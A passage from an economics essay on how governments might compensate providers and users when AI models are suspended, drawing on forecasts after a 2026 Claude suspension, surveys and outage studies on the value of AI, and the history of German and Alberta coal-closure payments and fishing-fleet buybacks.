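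The June shutdown offers some evidence on this last cost. Anthropic was still private, so it had no share price to track, but the forecasting firm FutureSearch already had a financial model of the company and re-ran it on 18 June, six days into the shutdown. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares the old and new forecasts. The ranges in the table are 80 per cent intervals, so FutureSearch gave the outcome a one-in-ten chance of falling below each range and the same chance of falling above it.

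| FutureSearch forecast | Before the shutdown | On 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, May 2027 | $93bn ($58bn to $145bn) | $93bn ($58bn to $149bn) |
| Market value 90 days after the first public share sale | $1.05tn ($750bn to $1.60tn) | $1.09tn ($627bn to $1.84tn) |
| Date of the share sale | 20 Dec 2026 (Sep 2026 to May 2027) | 15 Dec 2026 (Sep 2026 to Apr 2028) |
| Chance of a sale before 21 May 2027 | about 88% | about 78% |

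The medians hardly moved. FutureSearch attributes the small rise in market value to the high price that investors had just paid for SpaceX, not to the order. But the lower end of the valuation range fell by $123 billion, and the latest plausible date for the share sale slipped by almost a year. FutureSearch attributes these changes to disclosure, because Anthropic would have to warn investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice, and regulators might take longer to review the filing.

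When the government lifted the order, the lower end of the valuation range recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the median forecast date. This is consistent with the shutdown having a small lasting effect, but it doesn't establish what the shares would have sold for without the shutdown.

A formula based on expected revenue would therefore have awarded Anthropic almost nothing in June, which seems about right for a short suspension of only the top models. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, ran on models that the order didn't touch, and FutureSearch's forecast of its revenue rose slightly. FutureSearch also expected Fable 5 back by about 22 July. Neither condition would hold in a long suspension of models that customers had built on for years. The loss that remained after June was mostly fear of another suspension, which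 a government could reduce more cheaply by publishing rules on when it may suspend a model than by paying compensation.

### What people would accept to give up AI

Many users pay nothing for a chatbot, and they don't keep track of what it is worth to them. Economists therefore ask about willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which someone would give the service up. This is usually higher than willingness to pay, the most someone would pay to keep the service, partly because income doesn't limit it. A blind man who uses AI to read his post and has $50 to spare each month can't pay more than $50 to keep it, but he might turn down $500 a month to go without. People also tend to mind losing something more than they would have valued gaining it. The gap between the two measures is widest when the service has no substitute.

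Choosing between willingness to accept and willingness to pay means deciding whether users have a right to the service. Willingness to accept treats the service as already theirs, while willingness to pay treats it as something they must buy back. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) uses willingness to accept for people who already have access.

They surveyed samples of American adults who use generative AI, about 1,500 people in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. Each person answered one question. Would they give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a stated sum? The survey drew the sum at random from seven amounts: $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Nobody had to invent a price, which most people find difficult. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

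P(accept) = Λ(α + β ln p)

In this equation, p is the sum offered, α and β are estimated parameters, and Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The median, exp(−α/β), is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve showing the share of users who refuse each offer, from zero to $500.

In March 2026 the mean valuation was $124.50 a month, up from $98 eight months earlier. The median was only about $11.40, up from about $3.40 according to the paper's summary, though one passage gives $2.27. A minority of users with very high valuations raise the mean far above the median. Twelve per cent refused even $500, so the true mean is probably higher. The median valuation was $36.90 higher among regular users than among infrequent ones, and people who used AI at work also valued it more. Multiplying the mean by 115 million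 American users over twelve months gives about $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the total to $183 billion in July 2026. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from new users.

*The consumer surplus from AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) quotes an article in which Collis and Brynjolfsson estimate that AI benefited Americans by roughly $97 billion in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in about $7 billion in revenue from it. A scheme that compensates only providers would therefore not cover most of the loss.

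The survey covered the loss of every AI tool, whereas a suspension of the strongest models would leave the older ones running. Two months at the average valuation comes to $249 per user, or about $28.7 billion across the United States, which is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the loss. The researchers found no significant difference between the valuations of people who used one tool and people who used several, or between users of different brands, which suggests that the average user can swap one tool for another. They also warn that answers to hypothetical questions may differ from what people would really do.

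The survey answers already account for money saved, because someone who gives up AI for a month can stop paying for it. A scheme that paid out $124.50 and also refunded the subscription would pay for the same loss twice. But if the provider keeps charging during the suspension, the user also loses the fee, and a refund then moves that money from provider to user without changing the total loss.

### What a business or public body loses

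A company can measure its loss more directly. It can add the cost of its best fallback, the cost of changing over and the profit on work the fallback cannot do, then subtract the fees it no longer pays. Suppose an accountancy firm normally spends $4,000 a month on a strong model. During a 60-day suspension it saves $8,000 in fees, but pays $3,000 for an older model, $25,000 for temporary staff and $6,000 to change its systems, and turns away a job that would have earned $5,000 in profit. Its loss is $31,000, and invoices support nearly all of it.

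Public bodies have no profits to lose, so their compensation covers the extra cost of delivering the same service plus an amount for delay. A hospital might pay clerks to work overtime and still see patients later than usual. Payroll records show the cost of the overtime, but compensating for the wait requires an official value for a day's delay, which the scheme should set in advance and apply to all hospitals.

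A security team's loss depends on whether an attack happens, so an assessor could estimate the expected loss by multiplying the increase in the chance of a successful attack by the damage it would do. If a two-month delay in finding flaws raises the chance of a $50 million breach by 0.2 percentage points, the expected loss is $100,000. No company has good data for the 0.2 figure, so it is the weakest part of the estimate.

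### Bans and outages

Surveys record what people expect to lose, while bans and breakdowns let economists see what people do when a service disappears. In the best-known case, the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned about four weeks later. Economists used public records of work on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in nearby countries over the same days. Anything that changed in Italy alone was probably an effect of the ban.

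Much of the difference between the results comes from the length of the comparison. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new version of a program fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. Use of tools that evade internet blocks rose sharply, and the economists suspected that time spent getting round the ban caused much of the drop.

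A year later the same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. They found that the ban had no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, though these developers completed fewer routine tasks. Less experienced developers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, perhaps because they no longer spent time correcting ChatGPT's mistakes.

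Both of those papers looked at only a few days after the ban. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for longer, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity, measured by new projects, changes to code and proposals for changes, by 6.4 per cent. It cut the use of new programming languages, the paper's measure of learning, by 8.4 per cent. When access returned, reviews and discussions of other people's work rose by 9.6 per cent.

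The early papers covered only a few days, which is too short to show a loss of learning, so an assessor who relied on them would have paid almost nobody. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is also a poor guide to the losses a suspension would cause in 2026, because ChatGPT was then four months old and Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and the chatbots Claude and Bard.

Later outages are more informative about dependence. Cheng Qiang, an accounting professor, and colleagues examined eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell during them by roughly 6 per cent according to one Singapore Management University article, and by roughly 10 per cent according to another. By comparison, a power cut that affects 0.5 per cent of American electricity customers lowers stock turnover by 3 to 7 per cent on its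 first full day. Many trades simply happen later, so a fall in trading volume does not measure the loss in dollars.

The most detailed outage study, Wu (2026) in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 709 disrupted software developers at companies that make AI models and lasted between one and 24 hours. Wu then studied people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when each new program is installed and when it trades.

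On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of operators releasing a new trading program fell to 67 per cent of its usual level. It was 82 per cent the next day and 66 per cent the day after, then rebounded to 123 per cent. Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent below normal, though the margin of error is wide and the rebound could be chance. Programs already built with AI's help traded at 99 per cent of their normal rate during outage hours, so the outage mainly reduced new releases.

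### Why 60 days cost more or less than 60 separate days

Multiplying the loss from a one-day outage by 60 doesn't give a reliable estimate of the loss from a two-month suspension. Wu's figures show one reason. Over the first three days, operators lost the equivalent of 0.85 of a normal day's releases, and they made up 0.23 of it on the fourth. People recover part of the loss from a short outage within days by catching up on postponed work, but they can't postpone work for two months.

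In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, including students, a developer and an English tutor, to work for four days without AI. Participants put tasks off until the study ended, accepted lower standards in their writing and worked overtime after misjudging how long tasks would take. One said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, which suggests that four days without AI is easier to tolerate when people can choose the timing.

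Other losses shrink over time. Users will switch to another service if they know theirs will be gone for 60 days, but they wait during an outage. People also keep some of the benefit of having used AI. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Economics of Generative AI*, customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant continued to outperform those who never had while the assistant was down. Over longer periods, however, Bonabi and colleagues found that people miss the chance to learn new skills. A small company may also run out of cash.

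Multiplying a one-day loss by the length of a suspension can give a total that is far off. A hypothetical law firm loses $10,000 of work a day without its AI model, but after a one-day outage it recovers $7,000 by working late, so its net loss is $3,000. In a 60-day suspension, it loses $10,000 a day for the ten days it takes to move to an older model, spends $60,000 on the move, and then loses $1,000 a day for the remaining 50 days because the older model is slower. The total is $210,000. Multiplying the net one-day loss by 60 gives $180,000, and multiplying the gross loss by 60 gives $600,000. A firm with no other model to move to would lose the full $600,000.

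The method should depend on how long the suspension lasts. For a day or two, net losses are so small that most claims would cost more to check than they are worth. For several weeks, the cost of switching makes up most of the loss, and the firm's invoices are good evidence of it. For longer suspensions, the assessor must compare the firm with similar firms that kept access, as the economists did with Italy and its neighbours. A worldwide mutual suspension would make that comparison impossible, because no similar firm would still have the service.

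### The totals for the invented case

In this example, users lose $4.2 billion in A, $1.64 billion in B and $1 billion in C over the 60 days. These figures are invented, as are the shares used to calculate the providers' losses. If A had as many AI users as the United States, $4.2 billion would be about $36 per user, roughly a seventh of the $249 that two months without any AI would cost the average American user. That is plausible for a suspension that leaves the older models available, but no survey has measured the loss from such a suspension.

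| Billions of dollars over 60 days | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue the suspended models would have earned | 6.00 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Minus revenue that moves to older models | 2.40 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Minus running costs avoided | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Providers' loss | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Users' loss | 4.20 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| **Total loss** | **6.00** | **2.00** | **1.00** |

A's total loss equals its original $6 billion of forgone revenue only by coincidence, since users now bear most of it. The suspension costs the three states $9 billion in total, compared with $7.2 billion when only revenue is counted. If each state values the added safety at *v* billion dollars, the surplus is now 3*v* − 9, so the suspension is worthwhile when *v* exceeds 3 instead of 2.4. A still gains only if *v* exceeds 6.

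## Setting the price of a shutdown

In the invented case, A's providers lose $1.8 billion if 40 per cent of their revenue moves to older models and they avoid costs equal to half of the rest. They know both percentages much better than any government does. If they report 20 and 30 per cent instead, neither number looks absurd, and their claim rises to $3.36 billion.

When a government pays for a shutdown, the owner knows its true loss and gains by overstating it. The government can apply a formula to the owner's accounts, negotiate a single sum, or hold a reverse auction, in which owners state the payment they would accept and the lowest offers win. An owner can exaggerate under any of these methods by distorting the inputs to a formula, holding out in a negotiation, or adding a margin to its bid. In an auction, though, an owner that adds too much may lose to a competitor, so if enough owners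 compete, the government can get a reasonable price without knowing anyone's costs.

### How a reverse auction can fail

Suppose a government needs 100 units of capacity offline, and three firms offer 40 units each. Ash would accept $10 million a unit, Birch $15 million and Cedar $30 million. The government buys the cheapest units first, so it takes all 40 from Ash, all 40 from Birch and 20 from Cedar. If it pays each firm its own bid, Ash receives $400 million and Birch and Cedar receive $600 million each, for a total of $1.6 billion.

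That total holds only if the firms bid honestly. Ash and Birch can supply only 80 units between them, so the government has to buy 20 from Cedar at almost any price. If it has announced a ceiling of $60 million a unit, Cedar can bid $60 million, and the total rises to $2.2 billion. Ash and Birch could do the same, because any two of the three firms have only 80 units between them. If all three bid the ceiling, the government pays $6 billion for closures that cost the firms $1.6 billion. The government could lower the ceiling to $25 million, but then Cedar would not sell and the government would be 20 units short.

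If a fourth firm, Elm, offered 40 units at $35 million each, the government could do without any one of the four. A firm that bid above $35 million a unit would risk losing its sale to Elm, so the bill couldn't go much above $3.5 billion. Elm's offer could save the government $2.5 billion even if Elm sold nothing.

The cheaper firms still gain by bidding above their costs, up to roughly Elm's price. A payment rule known from the work of the economist William Vickrey removes this incentive by paying each winner what it would have cost to replace its units with the next cheapest offers. To replace Ash's 40 units, the government would buy 20 more from Cedar and 20 from Elm for $1.3 billion, so Ash receives that amount. Its bid affects only whether it sells, so it has no reason to lie. By the same reasoning, Birch receives $1.3 billion and Cedar $700 million. The total is $3.3 billion, about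 twice what the closures cost the firms.

### Germany's hard-coal auctions

Germany used both auctions and negotiation to set payments for closing coal plants. In 2018 the government appointed the Coal Commission, a body of politicians, businesses and other interest groups, which proposed ending coal power by 2038. A law of August 2020 adopted that date. Under the law, owners of plants that burn hard coal would compete for payments in auctions, as would owners of plants of up to 150 megawatts that burn lignite, a soft brown coal that pollutes more. Owners of larger lignite plants would negotiate with the government.

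The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's energy network regulator, ran the auctions. It announced how many megawatts it wanted to close, and owners bid a price per megawatt. The law set a maximum price for each round, according to SMARD, the regulator's electricity data website. Each winner received the price it had bid and had to stop burning coal by a fixed date.

When owners offered to close more capacity than the regulator needed, it divided each bid by the plant's average yearly carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt and accepted the lowest results first, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). Suppose one owner bids €60,000 per MW for a plant that emits 5,000 tonnes a year for each megawatt, and another bids €50,000 for a plant that emits 2,500 tonnes. The higher bid wins, because closing that plant costs €12 per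 tonne of yearly emissions and closing the other costs €20.

The table shows five of the seven rounds.

| Round | Capacity sought (MW) | Capacity accepted (MW) | Accepted bids (€ per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 4,788 | 6,047 to 150,000 |
| Second | 1,500 | 1,514 | 0 to 59,000 |
| Third | 2,481 | 2,133 | 0 to 155,000 |
| Fourth | 433 | 532 | 75,000 to 116,000 |
| Seventh | 542 | about 280 | 45,000 to 85,200 |

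The first round, in 2020, went well for the government. The average price was €66,259 per MW, against a ceiling of €165,000. The total was about €317 million, compared with about €790 million if every winner had been paid the ceiling. The regulator accepted more capacity than it wanted because it took all of the plant that brought the total past 4,000 MW. According to S&P Global, the winners included Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg and RWE's Westfalen plant, both efficient and only five years old.

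In the second round the ceiling was €155,000, but no winner asked for more than €59,000, the regulator reported in *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). Bids were low partly because owners were competing, and partly because the government planned to stop compensating them after 2027 and order the remaining plants to close. Business Recorder's *Germany awards second round of permits to close hard coal plants* reported that owners were bidding as low as possible for fear of missing out. Their bids therefore measured what they would lose by closing now instead of closing later without compensation, so a government without the power to order a closure would have to pay more.

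The third round was the first in which owners offered too little capacity. The regulator accepted all 11 bids, including at least one at the ceiling, according to its *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). The average price rose to about €102,799 per MW, 55 per cent above the first round's, but stayed well below the ceiling, probably because the owners didn't know in advance that every bid would win. The regulator added the shortfall to the next round, which attracted enough bids, Clean Energy Wire reported.

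Competition failed again when a round during the energy crisis drew too few bids. The regulator ordered the carmaker VW to close one of its power units, which VW already intended to close sooner than required, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany continues coal exit auctions amid energy crisis*. In the last round, only plants smaller than 150 MW took part, and they offered about half the capacity the regulator wanted. To help make up the difference, the regulator banned another plant from burning coal. From then on, it would order the oldest plants to close without compensation, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023).

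Clean Energy Wire reported that, by the regulator's count, the auctions will have stopped more than 40 plants, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW, from burning coal. The prices look low, but it is less clear how much the payments changed. Owners who were already about to close a plant lose the least by selling and can bid the lowest, so an auction tends to pick plants that would soon have closed without payment. Dividing bids by past emissions does not correct this, because a plant that is about to close has high past emissions but few still to come. A bid of zero suggests that the owner would lose nothing by selling. The regulator said after the third round that Germany would still meet its target for 2022, partly because other plants were closing or changing fuel outside the scheme.

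### The lignite settlements

Germany gave two reasons for not holding an auction among the owners of its large lignite plants. Lignite yields too little energy for its weight to be worth carrying far, so each plant burns coal from a nearby mine, and closing the plant changes how the owner must run the mine and restore the land. Two companies, RWE and LEAG, together controlled 90 per cent of the capacity. The European Commission, the EU's competition authority, accepted these reasons in *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024).

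Germany agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. In return, the companies accepted fixed closing dates and gave up their right to sue. RWE put its own loss at €8.7 billion, €5.5 billion in lost profits plus €3.2 billion in extra costs. Greenpeace calculated that the government could justify paying RWE at most €154 million. It assumed lower profits from lignite, subtracted the fixed costs that closing a plant saves, and counted three years of lost profit instead of four or five.

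EU law restricts state aid, meaning public money that favours particular firms, so Germany could not pay until the Commission approved. In March 2021 the Commission opened an investigation and published its doubts in *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)*. Germany had calculated that closing early would cost RWE €1.525 billion in profits, more than the compensation of €1.337 billion. Both figures are present values, which count money received later as worth less. But the calculation assumed that RWE's plants would otherwise run for between 48 and 70 years, the last of them until 2061, while consultants advising Germany on mining costs had assumed lives of 40 to 55 years. When four RWE units due to close after 2030 were left out of the calculation, the lost profits fell to €0.64 billion, less than half of the compensation.

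The Commission's other doubts also concerned what the companies would have done without the law:

- Germany had used price forecasts from 2018, before a rise in the price of carbon permits sharply reduced lignite's profits.
- It had supplied detailed figures for only two plants, and no test of how far the result depended on its assumptions.
- It had counted 14 years of lost profits for Niederaußem D, an RWE unit that closed at the end of 2020, but could not confirm that the unit met pollution standards due to apply from August 2021.
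- It had credited LEAG with profits from coal in two areas that the company did not yet have permission to mine.
- Its consultants had estimated the extra cost of restoring the mines from public information, and admitted that the companies knew more.

Several critics told the Commission that the plants would have closed without any payment. They estimated that about 90 per cent would be at least 25 years old by their closing dates, old enough for owners to have recovered their investment, and argued that most were losing money. They also feared that owners would keep bad plants running to qualify for compensation. Germany answered this last point well, because the law set only the latest closing dates and a company that closed sooner would still receive the full amount.

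Germany's revised calculation for RWE was much more careful. It covered only units due to close by March 2025 and counted no profits after 2026. It also replaced the old forecasts with prices from the electricity exchange, where companies sell power up to three years ahead, and included the fixed costs of mining. By this calculation, eight units would have earned €2.2 billion, more than the compensation, now worth €1.7 billion. The Commission excluded the profits claimed for 2026, but the remaining €2.0 billion still exceeded the compensation, and it approved the payment in December 2023. The instalments will run until 2030, according to RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023).

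The Commission also used this calculation to answer the claim that the plants would have closed anyway, reasoning that profitable plants would have kept running. But the average German wholesale electricity price had risen from €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022, largely because Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies. Eight local companies objected that Germany was using wartime prices to justify a sum it had promised under different conditions. Their objection has merit, because the calculation is good evidence that RWE did not end up overcompensated but weak evidence of whether Germany negotiated a sensible price in 2020. When Germany recalculated, it no longer claimed any lost profits for Niederaußem D.

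In October 2022 RWE agreed to close its three newest lignite units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra money. These were among the units that accounted for more than half of the lost profits in Germany's first calculation. Germany explained that RWE would earn more in the meantime by running two older units for 15 months longer, which is plausible at 2022 prices. Even so, RWE probably did not expect the three newest units to earn very much in the eight years it gave up.

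The Commission took longer to approve LEAG's payment because LEAG's plants close between 2028 and 2038, and EU guidelines normally require a new calculation when a plant closes more than three years after the government grants compensation. Germany's parliament amended the contract on 6 November 2025, and the Commission announced its approval twelve days later, according to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025). The €1.75 billion became a maximum, and LEAG will first receive payment for the fixed extra costs of closing early, such as supporting workers and restoring mines. A formula will then determine its lost profits when each plant closes, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. The German economy ministry put the fixed costs at about €1.2 billion and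 reserved about €550 million for lost earnings, subject to market and carbon prices, World Energy reported.

By Germany's own figures, its settlements for closing lignite plants averaged €483,000 per MW, about seven times the average in the first hard-coal auction. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because lignite plants have cheap fuel and their owners also had to change their plans for the mines. It also doesn't prove that a lignite auction would have saved money, since RWE and LEAG would have had little competition.

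### Alberta's payments

In 2015 the Canadian province of Alberta announced that coal plants would have to close or eliminate their emissions by the end of 2030. Of its 18 coal units, 12 were already due to close or switch to natural gas before then, so the province excluded them before negotiating and paid only for the other six (Morgan, 2016, *Alberta strikes $1.36 billion deal with coal companies*). Using the existing schedule settled much of the question that troubled the European Commission, because no owner could claim for a plant that was going to stop burning coal anyway.

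The three owners, Capital Power, TransAlta and ATCO, agreed to share 97 million Canadian dollars a year for 14 years, a total of C$1.36 billion. Capkun (2016) reported in *$1.1 billion in off-coal transition payments for ATCO, Capital and TransAlta* that the government described this as C$1.1 billion in 2016 dollars. Capital Power's share was C$52.4 million a year. Lock reported in *Capital Power reaches agreement with the Government of Alberta* that, in return, the company had to stay in Alberta's electricity market and support the communities around its plants until 2030.

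The payment covered money Capital Power had invested in its plants and would not recover after 2030, and did not depend on a forecast of lost profits. Past spending appears in a company's accounts, so it is harder to exaggerate than profits the company might have earned decades later. Brian Vaasjo, Capital Power's chief executive, told Business in Edmonton that the settlement repaid shareholders while recognising that some plants could keep running on gas.

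Alberta finished retiring its coal plants in 2024, six years before the deadline, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). If the owners could profitably leave coal that early, burning it after 2030 was probably worth less to them than the province had assumed. This does not prove that Alberta overpaid, because the agreement allowed the owners to convert plants to gas, and market conditions may have changed after they signed. But Alberta, like Germany, had promised a fixed amount, so its payments did not fall when coal became less valuable.

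### How overpayment shows

Governments rarely learn an owner's true loss, but a rise in the owner's share price can be a sign that they paid too much. *Alberta makes $1.36-billion deal with power producers to shutter coal units* (Lewis, 2016) reports that TransAlta's shares rose by 17.09 per cent and Capital Power's by 9.58 per cent on the day after Alberta announced its deal. The news was clearly better than investors had expected. But they may have expected no compensation at all, in which case even a payment smaller than the loss would have lifted the shares. The province also settled a dispute with Capital Power over cancelled electricity contracts on the same day, so the compensation can't account for the whole rise.

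In an auction, bids close to the ceiling are a warning that the price may be too high, especially when owners offer less capacity than the government needs. In a negotiated deal, the warning signs are claims that depend on years far in the future and claims that shrink when somebody checks individual plants. The clearest example is Niederaußem D, whose 14 years of claimed profits fell to zero.

An AI provider could exaggerate in much the same way, although over months instead of decades. Suppose a provider claims 60 days of lost sales for a model that it had planned to replace after 20. It should receive 20 days' compensation for that model and provide separate evidence for any claim about the delayed replacement. Internal launch plans, customer notices and contracts with cloud companies from before the suspension would show what the provider intended. An assessor could also check the provider's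 accounts afterwards to see how much revenue moved to older models, instead of trusting a forecast.

### Choosing a method for an AI suspension

An auction suits a partial cut in AI services. If a government wanted a tenth of a country's AI computing capacity offline for 60 days, and dozens of data-centre operators together offered to shut down a third, they would have to compete. The government would need to avoid paying for old chips that their owners were about to scrap. It could also adapt the German method of ranking bids by emissions, and rank them by how much each closure reduces the danger, though danger is harder to measure than carbon dioxide. In the second German round, the regulator added a surcharge when ranking plants that the grid needed, and none of them won. A similar surcharge could protect an AI service that hospitals rely on.

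An auction is the wrong method for the invented case. A and B need all of their strongest models offline, so every provider is in Cedar's position and can bid the ceiling. A company that provides two of the models might offer neither until the government raises its price. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank that studied the coal auctions, calls reverse auctions "not a universal solution". Auctions also take time. The German regulator announced the first auction results about four months after the coal law passed, whereas Anthropic had to switch off its models within hours in June 2026.

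When every provider must stop, a formula fixed in advance is better. The government can require audited accounts, set a maximum payment and recalculate after the suspension, as Germany will for LEAG. If A pays on the providers' own claim of $3.36 billion and later finds that 40 per cent of revenue did move and costs fell by half, it can recover $1.56 billion. But recalculating gives a provider less reason to help customers switch to its older models, because it must repay whatever it earns from them. The government could let it keep a small part of that revenue.

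The scheme can also make exaggeration costly. In the 1960s the economist Arnold Harberger proposed that owners should declare the value of their own property for tax and have to sell it to anyone who offered that price. An AI provider could likewise declare what a 60-day suspension would cost it, pay a yearly levy on that amount and receive the declared amount if the suspension happens. If the chance of a suspension in any year is 5 per cent and the levy is 5 per cent of the declared loss, A's providers would pay $90 million a year on their true loss of $1.8 billion. If they declared $3.6 billion, they would pay another $90 million a year, which equals the extra compensation they could expect on average. The arrangement fails if a provider knows better than the government that a suspension is coming, so providers would have to declare their losses long before any alarm.

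Negotiation is most useful when a provider's loss has unusual parts that no formula covers, or when the government wants something extra, such as RWE and LEAG's promise not to sue. It also gives a large provider more power than any other method does, particularly if the government has a deadline for reaching an agreement. A government can limit that power by deciding in advance what happens if the talks fail. In Germany's auctions, the fallback was compulsory closure without compensation. For A, it could be payment by the formula, so that a provider holding out for $3.36 billion would receive $1.8 billion if it didn't settle. A can do this only if its law allows it to suspend the models without the providers' consent.

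## Keeping paid-off capacity from coming back

A government can pay a fair price for a shutdown and still end up with as much of the activity as before, because the remaining owners can expand and those who left can return. This has long happened in fishing, where governments respond to oversized fleets with buybacks, which pay owners to give up boats or licences permanently. The European Commission estimated in 2013 that scrapping boats would cost the EU budget close to €1.3 billion between 2000 and 2015.

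The European Court of Auditors' *Have EU measures contributed to adapting the capacity of the fishing fleets* (2011) assessed the results. Between 1992 and 2008, the fleet of the twelve countries that belonged to the EU in 1992 shrank by 29 per cent in tonnage and engine power. Over the same period, better equipment increased each boat's ability to catch fish by about 3 per cent a year, or 60 per cent in total. The fleet could therefore catch about 14 per cent more in 2008 than in 1992 (0.71 × 1.6 ≈ 1.14).

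Much depends on that 3 per cent, which was the Commission's estimate. At 2 per cent a year, the fleet's ability to catch fish would have fallen by 2.5 per cent. An article on FiskerForum, a fishing news site, objected that scrapping schemes in the United Kingdom, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and France had done a great deal to rebuild fish stocks, above all North Sea cod and plaice. Both accounts can be true, since the schemes may have kept the fleet's catching ability roughly level when technology would otherwise have raised it.

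### How a fleet grows back

As with Germany's coal plants, the first fishing boat owners to sell are usually those with the least to lose. According to *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, a chapter in a 2007 book that Curtis and Squires edited, sellers in several programmes had older boats that needed repairs and caught fewer fish. Many were close to retirement and would soon have stopped fishing anyway.

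The EU auditors found worse cases. France paid €1.28 million to scrap a boat whose navigation licence had expired about two years before officials accepted the application. Spain accepted boats that had fished for at least 120 days in the year before the owner applied. One boat met that requirement even though it had burned nine months earlier, and its owner received €1.6 million. An English owner had already moved his boat's licence to another of his boats. On the authorities' advice, he licensed the old boat again for nine days and then received £14,000 for scrapping it.

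Some owners keep a fishing licence for years while hardly using it, so that they can return if fishing improves. A buyback removes competitors, which improves fishing and brings idle boats back to sea. A programme can prevent this by buying the idle licences as well, although doing so removes almost no fishing at the time. Australia bought idle licences in its South East Trawl Fishery, but the owners apparently spent the money on boats they were still using.

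Owners also increase the fishing power of the remaining boats, a practice that the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* calls "capital stuffing". An owner who may not add a second boat can still fit a stronger engine or better gear to the first. Public money sometimes funded these upgrades. The EU fund that paid for scrapping also paid for a new propulsion system on a British boat, and the skipper told the auditors that the extra speed had raised his catch.

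Sellers can also put their payment back into fishing. In New England, owners had to scrap their boats, sink them, or use them for something other than fishing, but several bought new boats with the money and returned to the same fishery. Where owners may keep a boat, they can move it to another fishery that already has too many boats. Norway let owners sell boats abroad, which can move the overfishing to another country.

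Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) examined the complaint that capacity seeps back after buybacks. In *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, they argue that an owner who expects a buyback has a reason to build more now. Suppose a boat costs $1 million to build and is equally likely to earn $1.6 million or $0.3 million, depending on how fishing goes. The average is $0.95 million, so nobody builds the boat. If owners expect the government to buy out struggling boats for $0.5 million each, the average rises to $1.05 million and building becomes worthwhile, which is a case of moral hazard.

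Owners have reason to doubt a government's promise that a buyback will be the last, because they know it will want another one when the fishing fleet is again too large. In *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* (2007), Clark, Munro and colleagues concluded that governments cannot rely on tradable catch quotas to remove this problem entirely. Norwegian boat owners reportedly planned to finance a buyback themselves but dropped the plan when they learned that the state would pay.

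### The Pacific groundfish buyback

Holland, Gudmundsson and Gates (1999), in *Do fishing vessel buyback programs work*, surveyed programmes around the world and found that governments with similar aims had designed them very differently, with important effects on the results. One of the better designs was introduced in 2003 for the groundfish fishery off the west coast of the United States, which the government had declared a disaster in 2000.

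The National Marine Fisheries Service ran a reverse auction in the summer of 2003 to buy out trawl boats. It ranked each bid relative to the boat's average revenue in its three best years between 1998 and 2001. A boat that rarely fished ranked badly unless its owner asked for very little, and nobody could improve a boat's record after hearing about the auction. The service spent $46 million on 91 of the 108 boats offered, which had earned 40 per cent of the trawl fleet's revenue in 2002. Their owners also gave up their crab and shrimp permits, and nobody could use the boats for commercial fishing again.

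Of the $46 million, $10 million was a federal grant. The rest was a loan that the remaining fishers are repaying over 30 years through a fee on their catch. More than 85 per cent of voters approved this arrangement in a referendum. The regulators also planned to divide the total catch into individual quotas. They announced that each boat's quota would depend on its catch up to 2003, so fishing harder later would not earn a bigger share. The quotas began in 2011, and the remaining boats received the shares that would have gone to the retired ones.

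Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico (2026), in *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs*, studied the boats that stayed after the buyback, using records from 1994 to 2010 to compare ports that had lost much of their fleet with ports that had lost little. Among 70 trawlers that fished for groundfish every year, revenue rose by 1.4 per cent for each percentage point of local capacity that the buyback removed. At the average reduction of 27.7 per cent, that is a 47 per cent rise. The gains lasted until the quotas began, which the economists take as a sign that fishing effort had not crept back. After operating costs and fees, these boats gained about $23.9 million over seven years, or $4.66 for each dollar they paid in fees.

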